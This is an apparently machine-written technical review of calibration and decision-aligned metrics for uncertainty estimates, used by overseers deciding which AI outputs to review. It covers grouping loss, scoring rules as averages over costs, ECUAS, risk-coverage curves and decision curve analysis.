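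Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the exact loss from miscalibration. With *t* as the review threshold and *p(s)* as the actual error rate at the score *s*, the loss for each output with that score is

$$h\,|p(s) - t|$$

if *s* and *p(s)* are on opposite sides of *t*, and 0 otherwise. For A-low's flagged outputs this is 20 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 5. They make up a fifth of the stream, so the loss is 1.0 per output, which is A's entire value. The distance between the stated and actual probabilities does not appear in the formula. If A-low had given 14% instead of 12%, its ECE would be smaller and the loss would be the same.

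The last two columns of the table show the value at face value and the value after refitting. The value at face value is what an overseer saves by acting on the stated probabilities. The value after refitting is what the overseer saves after using outputs of known correctness to estimate the actual error rate at each score. Decision value is the value after refitting, because its formula uses actual error rates. Only the value at face value can be negative.

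Refitting restores A-low because its scores still separate the two groups. The overseer finds that outputs with a stated 12% are wrong 40% of the time, and can either correct the number or keep it and lower the cut-off to 12%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the cut-off removes all the loss from miscalibration, provided the actual error rate never falls as the score rises. That condition fails if, for example, outputs with a stated 10% are wrong 30% of the time and those with a stated 20% are wrong only 3% of the time. Any cut-off low enough to send the first group to review then also sends the second. Correcting the probabilities avoids this.

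Recalibration cannot separate outputs that received the same score. Choosing the estimator with the lowest ECE would favor B, which gives every output the same score and is worth nothing, over A-wide, which is worth 1.0.

### The advantages of a calibrated score

A-wide matches A at a review cost of 3, but this depends on the review cost. The next table gives each version's value to an overseer who takes the probabilities at face value. An accepted error still costs 20.

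| Cost of a review | Review threshold | A | A-low | A-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

At a review cost of 10, the flagged outputs are not worth reviewing. An overseer who believes that 90% of them are wrong reviews them anyway and does worse than an overseer with no score. The calibrated score is never worth less than the other two versions, and its value is never negative.

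With a calibrated score, an overseer whose costs change can find the new cut-off by dividing the new review cost by the new cost of an error. With A-wide, the overseer would have to check whether the old cut-off still works, using outputs already labelled as correct or incorrect. This is a small task for one overseer, but a company that sells an estimator to many customers may not know their costs, and the customers may have no labelled outputs. Calibrating the score once lets all of them use it with their own costs.

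Miscalibrated scores also give misleading forecasts of loss, even when the decisions are right. At the base costs, someone who trusts A-wide expects to lose about 0.62 per output but loses 1.0, and someone who trusts A-low expects to lose 0.64 but loses 2.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well their formula predicts the benefit of recalibration. They used six pre-trained models for detecting hate speech, 14 datasets and 11 decision thresholds between 1% and 99%. For each combination, they estimated the loss from miscalibration and measured how much the decisions improved after isotonic regression. This standard method fits a rising curve from stated to actual probabilities. The estimates explained 88% of the variation in the improvement. The ECE and three other measures of calibration error were very weakly related to the improvement, because a badly calibrated model can have all its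 scores on the correct side of a threshold.

More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Methods that also used the text, such as fine-tuning the model's last layer, produced larger gains, which suggests that much of the remaining loss came from differences between texts with the same score.

### Variation among outputs with the same score

Suppose the AI system answers customers' questions, and a tenth of the answers that A leaves unflagged concern a refund policy that changed yesterday. A quarter of these refund answers are wrong, and all the other unflagged answers are correct. The error rate among unflagged answers is still 2.5%, so A is still calibrated.

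An overseer who sees only A's scores accepts all the unflagged answers, which is the best use of those scores. Someone who could pick out the refund answers would review them, at a cost of 3 each instead of an expected loss of 5. The refund answers are 8% of the stream, so this would save another 0.16 per output.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this hidden variation by the "grouping loss", the variance of the true probabilities of error among outputs with the same score. For A's unflagged answers, it is about 0.0056. This variance matters only if some of the individual probabilities are on the other side of the threshold. If the same errors were spread evenly over a fifth of the unflagged answers, those answers would be wrong 12.5% of the time, which is below the threshold, so identifying them would save nothing.

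The variance alone therefore gives only a range for the loss. Let *r* be the actual error rate at a score, *G* the grouping loss there and *R* the average extra loss, compared with knowing each output's true probability. For the accept-or-review decision, the bounds are

$$h\,\max(G - V,\ 0)\ \le\ R\ \le\ \frac{h}{2}\left(\sqrt{G + (r-t)^2} - |r-t|\right)$$

where *V* is *r*(*t* − *r*) if *r* is below the threshold, and (1 − *r*)(*r* − *t*) otherwise. *V* is the largest variance that could occur with every individual probability still on the same side of the threshold as the average. In the refund example the bounds are 0.05 and 0.21 per unflagged answer, and the actual figure is 0.2. Near the threshold *V* is close to 0, so even a small amount of hidden variation there leads to some loss.

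To estimate the grouping loss, researchers need information about the outputs besides the score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs into regions and compare the error rates of inputs that have the same score but come from different regions. This comparison misses variation within a region, so it finds only part of the grouping loss. In the hate-speech experiments, the resulting estimates explained about half of the variation in how much more fine-tuning and similar methods gained than recalibration did. Calibration errors, the Brier score and AUROC each explained at most 10%.

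Language models show the same problem. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) studies how calibration on average can hide differences between groups, such as questions about people of different nationalities. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) develops estimators of grouping loss that need fewer samples and approach the true value as the sample grows. It also estimates the "excess decision risk", the extra loss a decision maker should expect from acting on a model's confidence instead of the true probability.

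Melo and colleagues applied these estimators to language models answering questions whose outcomes are partly random. They found substantial grouping loss, which was lower in larger models and in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. The finding on instruction tuning is less certain than the finding on size, because an earlier abstract of the paper reported that instruction tuning increased grouping loss. The estimators also identify subgroups of questions on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

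The researchers then built cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes some questions to a stronger one. Their cascades passed on the questions with high excess decision risk and achieved higher accuracy at lower cost than competing designs. An overseer faces a similar problem, with a human reviewer in place of the stronger model. A question with a 50% chance of error may not be worth passing on if the outcome is random, because a stronger model could do no better. Excess decision risk excludes this unavoidable uncertainty.

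### People who know more than the score

In the refund example, the overseer may well know that the policy changed yesterday. The calibration guarantee then no longer covers the overseer, who can make better decisions than by taking A's probabilities at face value. Jessica Hullman, who also led the work on prediction sets, argued in a 2024 blog post that this is normal when experts use AI predictions. Organisations usually keep a human expert because they expect the expert to have information that the model lacks. If the expert had only the prediction to go on, the organisation could automate the decision.

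Hullman also notes that calibration describes averages, while doctors and other professionals may have to defend single decisions. Two calibrated predictors can give the same patient different probabilities. A doctor who followed one of them could not show from its calibration alone that the decision was as good as the available information allowed.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of people who receive AI advice, which have not found a simple benefit from calibration. Vodrahalli and co-authors found that people tended to do better when the confidence scores were distorted. Cao and co-authors found that people benefited from seeing confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offer a theoretical explanation. They argue that when a person has information the model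 lacks, the model's scores should be calibrated separately at each level of that person's own confidence. Otherwise, a score that is correct on average may be too high when the person feels sure and too low when the person has doubts.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a related effect when software combines a model's probabilities with a person's answer. They used 28,997 image classifications by 145 people and an image classifier whose calibration they could adjust. They combined the two with a standard formula that assumes the person and the classifier make errors independently. The combination was most accurate when the classifier had an ECE of 0.22, even though other settings were better calibrated. The person and the classifier judged the same picture, so the formula counted some of the evidence twice.

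In a second experiment, with skin-lesion images, the researchers simulated a person who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. With the person and the classifier using separate information, the best-calibrated classifier did give the best combined predictions.

### Delegating a decision to a person

In the review example, a reviewer fixes every error. In many systems the person may be wrong too, and the system needs a rule for whether the model or the person answers each case. The best rule delegates a case to the person when the person is more likely than the model to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a delegation rule must be calibrated finely enough to identify these cases.

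Suppose a model is right on 85% of both contract and tax questions, while a human expert is right on 95% of contract questions and 65% of tax questions. If the two kinds are equally common, the expert's average accuracy is 80%. That average is a calibrated estimate of the expert's accuracy, but a rule that uses it for every question never delegates to the expert, so the team is right 85% of the time. A rule that uses a separate estimate for each kind delegates the contract questions, which raises the team's accuracy to 90%.

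The delegation rule may also lack information that the expert has. The expert may know some of the clients personally and be much more accurate about their cases, while the software has no record of which clients the expert knows. The rule can then use only the expert's average accuracy over both kinds of client. Nalisnick and colleagues show that some avoidable errors remain unless the hidden information never changes whether the expert or the model is more likely to be right.

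Giving the rule all of the expert's information would solve this, but a model with the same information might not need the expert at all. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting the missing information only for cases near the boundary between delegating and not delegating. Their results on delegation are mainly theoretical and assume that both the person and the model are calibrated, at least over broad groups of cases. Since calibration is hard to verify in practice, a real delegation rule may do worse than the theory allows.

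### Calibration measures designed for decisions

Several research groups have redefined calibration in terms of the decisions people make with a model's predictions, partly because the usual definition can be impractical to check. For example, a model that predicts one of many diseases gives a probability for each, and checking every combination of probabilities could take more data than anyone has.

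Zhao and colleagues proposed "decision calibration", which applies to a stated set of loss functions. A user whose loss function is in the set can correctly predict their average loss, and cannot reduce it by switching to the decision rule for another loss function in the set. When the number of possible actions is limited, a developer can achieve this with a manageable amount of data. They report better decisions on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

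They also show which decisions the older kinds of calibration support. Many researchers check only whether a model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated. This kind of calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either give that answer or abstain for a fixed loss, a choice with the same structure as accepting or reviewing an output. It doesn't give the same guarantee to a doctor choosing among several treatments, because the best choice also depends on the probabilities of diseases other than the most likely one. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) takes a similar approach with "utility calibration", which measures calibration error relative to a utility function that represents a particular user's goals. It includes more robust versions of several existing measures as special cases.

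*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who doesn't know the users' goals. It measures the most that any user with bounded gains and losses could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the event's overall frequency. The paper shows that a good Brier score does not prevent such losses. In its example, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster always states 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. But a user offered bets at 9-to-1 odds earns an average of 0.3 per bet by following the forecasts and 0.4 by ignoring them.

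Good calibration is enough to keep these losses low, but it is not necessary. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a miscalibrated forecaster with a U-calibration error of 0. In a review setting, the equivalent is an estimator that gives every wrong output a 75% chance of error and every correct output a 25% chance, when half the outputs are wrong. Overseers who trust these scores do no worse than if they assumed a 50% chance of error for every output. However, an overseer who reviews any output with a score above 15% would review everything, even though the scores perfectly separate wrong outputs from correct ones. Low U-calibration error limits what users lose by trusting the scores, but it does not ensure that they benefit from the information in them.

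Hu and Wu's "calibration decision loss" measures this missed benefit. It is the most that recalibrating the predictions before acting on them could improve the payoff in any decision whose payoffs range from 0 to 1. It is 0 only for calibrated predictions and lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE.

This measure is hard to estimate from a sample because of the same overfitting that can affect a review rule. If every prediction is a different number, recalibrating on the sample replaces each one with the observed outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to have a large loss. Bairaktari and colleagues give an example in which the measured loss is at least 1/9 however large the sample, while the true loss is 0. They prove that no measure can both give an upper bound on the loss for everyone who acts on the exact predictions and approach 0 as the sample from a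 calibrated forecaster grows.

Their solution is to have users round each probability before acting on it, so that each rounded value covers many outcomes. A simple version with equal bins works, but its estimate improves slowly as the sample grows. Bairaktari and colleagues developed a measure with softer bins. Its estimate improves at nearly the best possible rate, and the measure still limits the loss in every decision.

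### Why a tolerance may not rank two estimators

In practice, an evaluator can show only that an estimator is calibrated to within some tolerance. In the review example, the formula for the loss from miscalibration gives a loss of at most 20 times the ECE from trusting the scores, so an ECE of 0.01 means a loss of up to 0.2 per output. At the base costs, calibrated A is worth only 0.15 more than calibrated D, so if both had errors within that tolerance, D could be the better one to trust.

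A tighter tolerance would not help an evaluator who knew nothing else, because it limits only the difference between the value of the estimates when taken at face value and their value after refitting. Estimator B has no value even though this difference is zero.

Worst-case measures can also favour the wrong estimator for a particular user. If an accepted error costs 20, an overseer who trusts A-low instead of refitting it can lose at most about 1.12 per output, which happens when a review costs just above 2.4. With A-wide, the maximum loss is about 2.0, when a review costs just below 18. A-low therefore has the better guarantee across all review costs, but when reviews cost 3, A-wide is worth 1.0 at face value and A-low is worth nothing.

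## Which evaluation metrics rank estimators by their use in decisions?

Benchmark designers rarely know what reviews and accepted errors will cost the people who later rely on the results, so most report metrics that don't require costs. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) compares 46 uncertainty estimators for language models on four tests of hallucination, which means stating things that the model's sources or training do not support. It uses AUROC and several other measures of how well the estimators' scores separate good answers from bad ones, none of which includes the cost of a mistake. The ranking of the estimators changed a good deal between tests and between models.

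Such a ranking can be wrong for some users. In the base example, estimator A flags 8 of every 10 wrong outputs and 12 of every 90 correct ones. Estimator D flags 5 of every 10 wrong outputs and no correct ones. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.83 for A and 0.75 for D, so A ranks higher regardless of the review cost. But when an accepted error costs 20, D is worth more than A at every review cost between 4 and 20.

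AUROC takes each correct output's score as a cut-off and averages the share of wrong outputs that score above it. These cut-offs come from the estimator's scores and don't depend on what users pay for a review. An evaluator could instead average the savings over users' review costs. If half the users pay 3 for a review and the other half pay 10, A saves them 0.5 per output on average and D saves them 0.675.

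### Scoring rules as averages over costs

The Brier score and log loss are also averages over costs, although neither formula includes a cost. If we measure every loss relative to the cost of an accepted error, *h*, a review costs *t* = *c*/*h*, which is also the review threshold. Reviewing a correct output therefore costs an overseer *t* more than accepting it, and accepting a wrong output costs 1 − *t* more than reviewing it. At the base costs, these two mistakes cost 0.15 and 0.85.

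Suppose an estimator assigns a 40% chance of error to an output that is wrong. Overseers with thresholds below 40% correctly review it. Those with thresholds above 40% accept it and lose 1 − *t* each, where *t* is the overseer's threshold. If thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is 0.6²/2, or 0.18. If the output is correct instead, overseers with thresholds below 40% waste a review and lose *t* each, and the average loss is 0.4²/2, or 0.08. The Brier scores in the two cases are 0.36 and 0.16, twice the average losses.

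Other scores put different weights on the thresholds. The general form is

$$\text{score}(s) = \int_0^1 w(t)\,\ell_t(s)\,dt$$

where *ℓₜ(s)* is what an overseer with threshold *t* loses by mistake when trusting the stated probability *s*, and *w(t)* is the weight on that threshold. Savage, Schervish and other statisticians showed that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this form. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* gives the weights behind three familiar metrics, which Buja, Stuetzle and Shen had published in 2005.

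| Metric | Weight on threshold *t* | Users who count most |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | All equally |
| Log loss | 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) | Those with thresholds near 0 or 1 |
| Accuracy | All the weight at *t* = 0.5 | Only those for whom both mistakes cost the same |

Accuracy here is the share of outputs classified correctly when a score above 50% marks an output as wrong and a score below 50% marks it as right. It suits only users for whom accepting an error is exactly twice as bad as reviewing an output.

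Log loss gives the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where users have the least need of an estimator. Near 0, a review costs so little relative to an error that the user can review everything. Near 1, a review costs almost as much as an error, so the user can accept nearly everything. The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, which puts half the weight on thresholds above 50%, where a review costs more than half as much as an error. Few people who oversee AI systems are likely to be in that position.

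Whether A or D ranks higher depends on which review costs are included. D has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.047 against 0.068) and log loss (0.196 against 0.228). D also has the higher decision value when all review costs from 0 to 20 are weighted evenly, with 0.43 against 0.23. Nearly nine tenths of that lead comes from review costs above 8, where A has no decision value. If the average covers only review costs from 1 to 6, A is ahead, with 0.80 against 0.73. Flores and co-authors proposed a version of the Brier score that excludes irrelevant thresholds in this way.

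### Decision-alignment

The same idea gives a test for metrics of any kind. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* calls a metric "decision-aligned" with a family of decisions if there is some weighting of those decisions under which the metric ranks predictions exactly as their average loss does, including ties. For every fixed set of outcomes *y* there has to be a strictly increasing function *g* such that

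$$g_y\big(M(f,y)\big) = \int L_\theta(f,y)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

for every set of predictions *f*. Here *M* is the metric, with lower values better, and *L* is the loss of a user with costs *θ* who acts on the predictions. The weighting *π*, which the paper calls a prior, must be the same for all outcomes. The function *g* is there because a metric can use a different scale from the loss and still give the same ranking.

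Expected calibration error (ECE) does not reliably rank estimators by their use in deciding whether to accept or review an output. When an overseer decides on each output separately, the total loss is the sum of the losses on each output, so changing one output's score affects only the loss on that output. Whether the change lowers the total loss therefore doesn't depend on the other scores, but whether it lowers ECE can, because ECE averages scores within bins.

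Changing one output's score, meaning its estimated chance of error, can raise or lower expected calibration error (ECE) depending on the scores of the other outputs in its group. If one of five outputs in a group is wrong, the observed error rate is 20%. When the other four scores are 20.5%, raising a correct output's score from 18% to 22% moves the group's average from 20% to 20.8%, and the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.8 percentage points. When the other four are 19.5%, the same change moves the average from 19.2% to 20%, and the calibration error falls from 0.8 points to 0. Raising a correct output's score can never help an overseer, because it either changes nothing or causes an unnecessary review.

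Ranking metrics such as AUROC fail for the same reason. At the base costs, raising a correct output's score from 12% to 20% moves it across the 15% threshold, and the overseer loses 3 on an unnecessary review. But AUROC falls only if some wrong output has a score between 12% and 20%.

The proof applies to decisions that people make one output at a time. It doesn't apply when someone must pick a fixed number of items from a list, because whether one item is picked depends on all the others. The paper examines that case separately, measuring how many of the top-scoring items the user wanted. None of the usual metrics is decision-aligned in that case either, because they depend on the whole dataset, while the user's result depends only on the items selected.

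### Metrics with a stated weighting

The paper proposes choosing the decisions and the weighting first, then using the weighted average loss as the metric. Such metrics, called "prior-weighted utility metrics" in the paper, are still proper scoring rules. They assess one stated probability per case and do not cover methods that also express doubt about that probability.

For yes-or-no decisions, the researchers weight thresholds by a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 10, which peaks at 10%. Its median is 14.8%, almost the same as the threshold in the base example. Nine tenths of the weight falls between 3.3%, where missing a problem is 29 times as bad as a false alarm, and 36.4%, where it is 1.7 times as bad. Only 0.6% of the weight is on thresholds above 50%, compared with half for the Brier score. Under this weighting, A is worth 0.71 per output and D 0.64, which reverses their order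 under the Brier score and log loss.

The paper also applies the method to numerical predictions. In its version of selective prediction, a user either issues a forecast and incurs the squared error as a penalty, or abstains and incurs a fixed penalty. Mean squared error is the right metric only for someone who never abstains. Log loss again puts most of its weight on users whose penalty for abstaining is close to zero, and it is decision-aligned only if the forecasts' certainty has an upper limit.

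To test the metrics, the researchers trained ten classifiers and ten models that predict numbers, each on five datasets. They compared each metric's ranking of the models with a ranking based on the results of the decisions themselves. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

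In yes-or-no decisions, the new metric agreed best on all five datasets, with median values from 0.58 to 0.80, compared with 0.50 to 0.69 for log loss and 0.16 to 0.61 for ECE. The gap between the new metric and log loss was much wider in selective prediction. On a wine-quality dataset, the new metric reached 0.66 and log loss −0.48, so choosing a model by log loss would have tended to pick a worse one. Results for picking a few items from a long list were mixed, and on one dataset the new metric's median was −0.11.

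The design of these tests favoured the new metrics, because the researchers drew the users' costs from the same distribution that they used as the weighting. They therefore repeated the tests with the peak of the cost distribution moved from 10% to 20%, 50% and 90%. Agreement fell somewhat, but the new metrics stayed among the best. Accuracy performed better as a metric when the peak was at 50%, as its weighting implies.

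The researchers also tried three cases with real payoffs. In one, a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it produces more or less than it offered, so it should hold back when the forecast is too uncertain. The models learned from June to November 2024 data and made forecasts for December.

| Metric | Median rank agreement with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
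| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| AUROC for detecting large errors | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| New metric for yes-or-no or abstention decisions | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| New metric for selecting items | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The new metrics have the highest medians, but every interval includes zero. One month of data from one wind farm is too little to show that any of these metrics tracks the payoff. The other two cases are more encouraging. When lenders decided whether to grant credit, the new metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with their returns, even though the customers' thresholds in one of the two datasets differed a lot from the assumed ones. In peer-to-peer lending, where a lender picks a few loans from many, the new metric for selecting items came second.

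### The option to reject an answer

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, consider systems that give both an answer and an uncertainty score, and users who can reject the answer. The user incurs a loss of 0 for accepting a right answer, 1 for accepting a wrong one, and *γ* for rejecting any answer. They trace this set-up to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. In the review example, *γ* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an accepted error, which is the review threshold. The user does best by accepting an answer when its probability of error, *u*, is at most *γ*.

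For a language model, *u* has to be the probability that the answer's meaning is wrong. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the probability of either wording alone understates how likely the answer is to be right. Estienne and colleagues see this as the theoretical reason that scores grouping answers by meaning had already worked better in experiments.

Since *γ* varies between users, the metric averages over it with weights proportional to *γ* raised to the power *n* − 1, where the evaluator chooses *n*. For open-ended questions with many possible answers, the cost of a single answer comes to

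$$C_n = u^{\,n+1} + \frac{n+1}{n}\,(1-u^n)\,e \quad (n>0), \qquad C_0 = u - e\ln u$$

where *e* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. ECUAS, short for "expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems", is the average of this cost over the test questions.

The penalty for a confident error depends on *n*. A wrong answer with a stated 1% chance of error receives a penalty of 4.6 when *n* is 0, 1.98 when *n* is 1 and 1.01 when *n* is 128. Small values put more weight on users for whom rejecting an answer does little harm compared with accepting a wrong one. Estienne and colleagues recommend setting *n* to 0 when accepting a wrong answer could have severe consequences. Large values put nearly all the weight on users who would accept almost any answer, and the metric approaches the plain error rate.

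ECUAS and the prior-weighted metrics average the same loss from the user's mistakes, *ℓₜ(s)*. ECUAS gives this loss the weight (*n* + 1)*t*ⁿ⁻¹ and adds a loss that no user can avoid. Even a user with perfect knowledge has to reject each wrong answer and incur a loss of *γ*, which averages 1 per wrong answer under the ECUAS weights. ECUAS is therefore the error rate plus a prior-weighted average loss. When *n* is 1, every *t* has the same weight, and for open-ended questions ECUAS equals the error rate plus the Brier score.

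If two estimators score the same outputs, the error rate is the same for both, so only the weighting can separate them. When *n* is 1, ECUAS is 0.168 for A and 0.147 for D, which puts D ahead. When *n* is 0, both score 0.247. The error rate matters when an evaluator compares systems that give different answers, since a system should get credit for being right more often as well as for identifying its errors.

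Estienne and colleagues point out that AUROC is unsuitable for comparing different systems, because it measures how well a system's scores separate its own right answers from its wrong ones. A system that makes more errors can still have the higher AUROC if its errors are easier to spot.

In the experiments, the choice of metric often changed the conclusion. GPT-2, an early language model, sorted news articles into topics. Its raw probabilities had a log loss 19% lower than that of a naive system that always outputs each topic's overall frequency, but it did no better than the naive system on ECUAS with *n* at 0. Of two image classifiers, ResNet20 did better on ECUAS when *n* was 0, and VGG19 did better when *n* was 1. VGG19 made fewer errors but was overconfident, which ECUAS penalizes more heavily at the lower *n*.

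They also tested four language models on 455 trivia questions, and checked the answers by hand because they had found that automatic grading was often wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash at *n* = 0, using the probability of the answer's text as the confidence gave an ECUAS of 0.21, far better than the 0.50 from asking the model to state its confidence. At *n* = 1, stated confidence was slightly better, at 0.113 against 0.121. The two methods use different prompts and so produce different answers, but their error rates differed by only about two answers out of 455. The large gap at *n* = 0 is more informative than the small one at *n* = 1.

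### The risk-coverage curve

For systems that can abstain, evaluators more often use the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. The evaluator accepts answers from least to most uncertain and plots the risk at each level of coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes the result in one number, and lower is better.

For estimator A, the risk is 2.5% until coverage reaches 80%, then rises to 10% as the flagged outputs are included. The area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.033 for A and 0.054 for D, so A is again ahead whatever the costs. The prediction-rejection ratio that Agnimo and colleagues report rescales the same area so that random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. A scores 0.71 and D scores 0.49.

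Estienne and colleagues criticise AURC because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether users can read them as probabilities. The two miscalibrated versions of A, A-low and A-wide, rank outputs in the same order as A and so have the same AURC. But at the base costs, an overseer who trusts A-low reviews nothing and saves nothing. ECUAS separates the three, and when *n* is 1, it is 0.168 for A, 0.183 for A-low and 0.218 for A-wide.

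In their data, recalibrating VGG19 on a 100-category image dataset cut its ECE from 0.20 to 0.04 and nearly halved its ECUAS at *n* = 0, but made its AURC slightly worse. An evaluator who looked only at AURC would have concluded that recalibration had not helped.

Some users don't need scores they can read as probabilities. An overseer with labelled outputs can find the best cut-off by trial, and A-low is then worth as much as A. Estienne and colleagues accept that their metrics may not suit such users. But AURC doesn't solve the problem, because it averages over levels of coverage instead of costs. An overseer who pays 10 for a review should choose D over A even after refitting both, but AURC ranks A higher.

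### Decision curves

Medical researchers had a way to compare predictions across costs long before these proposals. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for models that predict whether a patient has a disease. The analyst takes a threshold *t*, the risk at which a patient would choose treatment, and calculates the net benefit of treating everyone above it:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

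True positives are treated patients who have the disease, false positives are treated patients who do not, and *N* is the total number of patients. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) comes from the patient's threshold. Someone who would accept treatment once the risk of disease reaches 10% is willing to see nine people treated unnecessarily for each one who needs it, so each unnecessary treatment counts one ninth as much as a necessary one. The analyst plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

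Reviewing an output takes the place of treating a patient. At a threshold of 15%, A's net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.15/0.85, or 0.059, and D's is 0.05. Catching an error saves 17 at the base costs, so multiplying net benefit by 17 gives the decision values of 1.0 for A and 0.85 for D. The net benefit curves for A and D cross at a threshold of 20%, which corresponds to a review cost of 4.

With a curve, each user can look up the result at their own threshold, and nobody has to choose how to weight the thresholds. Weather forecasters and economists can use a similar plot, the Murphy diagram, when they don't know what decisions people will base on a forecast. But a benchmark of 46 estimators would have 46 curves for each task and model, and many might cross. Anyone who wants a single ranking still has to weight the thresholds.

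### Choosing the weighting

The obvious objection is that such a weighting is arbitrary, and for A and D the choice does decide the winner.

| Weighting of review costs, with an accepted error at 20 | Average value of A | Average value of D |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 3 and half at 10 | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Even from 0 to 20, as in the Brier score | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Even from 1 to 6 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Beta distribution with its peak at 2 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

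Conventional scores also involve a choice of weighting. An evaluator who reports the Brier score has used the weighting in the second row of the table, usually without saying so and perhaps without knowing it. If the weighting is stated, others can dispute whether it fits the users, and evidence about the actual burden of reviews and errors can settle some of the disagreement. If most reviews take three minutes and most accepted errors take between ten minutes and an hour to repair, the thresholds are mostly between 5% and 30%, and there is little reason to put half the weight above 50%, as the Brier score does.

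*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* recommends starting from a typical ratio of costs in the field and setting the spread by how confident the evaluator is in that ratio. The evaluator then checks whether the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles describe plausible users. The paper warns that someone could pick a weighting to make a favoured model win. The seller of D, for instance, could truthfully report a better Brier score to customers who all pay 3 for a review. As safeguards, the researchers suggest publishing the weighting, repeating the comparison with at least one other, and reporting the usual metrics alongside. They fixed their own weightings before the experiments and advise against tuning them on the data, since that would select costs that favour a particular model.

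Both proposals measure losses relative to a fixed scale, which in the review example is the loss from an accepted error, so they don't account for differences in stakes between users. Suppose one user loses 20 from an accepted error and another loses 300. A mistake that loses each of them a tenth of that amount counts the same in the metric, although the first user loses 2 and the second loses 30. An evaluator who wants to reduce total losses has to give the second user's relative losses fifteen times the weight of the first's.

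A is worth at least as much as C at every threshold, so no weighting ranks C above A. When two curves cross, the evaluator can report how much the weighting would have to change to reverse the order. For example, if all users pay either 3 or 10 for a review, A has the higher average value only when more than 77% of them pay 3. A company choosing one estimator for all its customers may not know the exact share, but it may well know whether it is above 77%.

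## Which kind of uncertainty should an estimate measure?

The metrics compared so far assume that an estimate should measure an output's chance of being wrong. But an output may be doubtful because the model lacks knowledge that someone else has, or because the question has no settled answer, and a reviewer can help more in the first case. Researchers usually call uncertainty epistemic if more information or a better model could remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the outcome itself, as with a fair coin toss. Total uncertainty includes both.

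*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) shows that machine learning researchers have used each term for several quantities. For example, "aleatoric uncertainty" has meant the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and these can differ. The paper proposes starting from a decision instead.

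### Uncertainty as the lowest expected loss

In this account, a person's uncertainty is the loss they expect from their best available action:

$$U = \min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,\theta)]$$

As before, *d* is the action, *θ* is the unknown truth and *L* is the loss. The expectation uses the person's current beliefs about *θ*. This quantity is also the first term in the formula for the expected value of sample information (EVSI).

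Familiar measures of uncertainty follow from particular losses. Suppose the action is to state a number *d*, and the loss is the squared distance between *d* and the true number *θ*. Let *μ* be the mean of *θ* under the current beliefs. Writing *d* − *θ* as (*d* − *μ*) + (*μ* − *θ*) and squaring it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(d-\theta)^2] = (d-\mu)^2 + \mathbb{E}[(\theta-\mu)^2]$$

because the cross term, 2(*d* − *μ*)(*μ* − *θ*), averages to zero. The person controls only (*d* − *μ*)², which disappears when *d* equals *μ*. The remaining loss is the variance. If the action is instead to state a probability for each outcome, and the penalty is the log loss, the best choice is to state one's actual beliefs. The expected loss is then the entropy of those beliefs. Variance and entropy therefore suit people with different losses.

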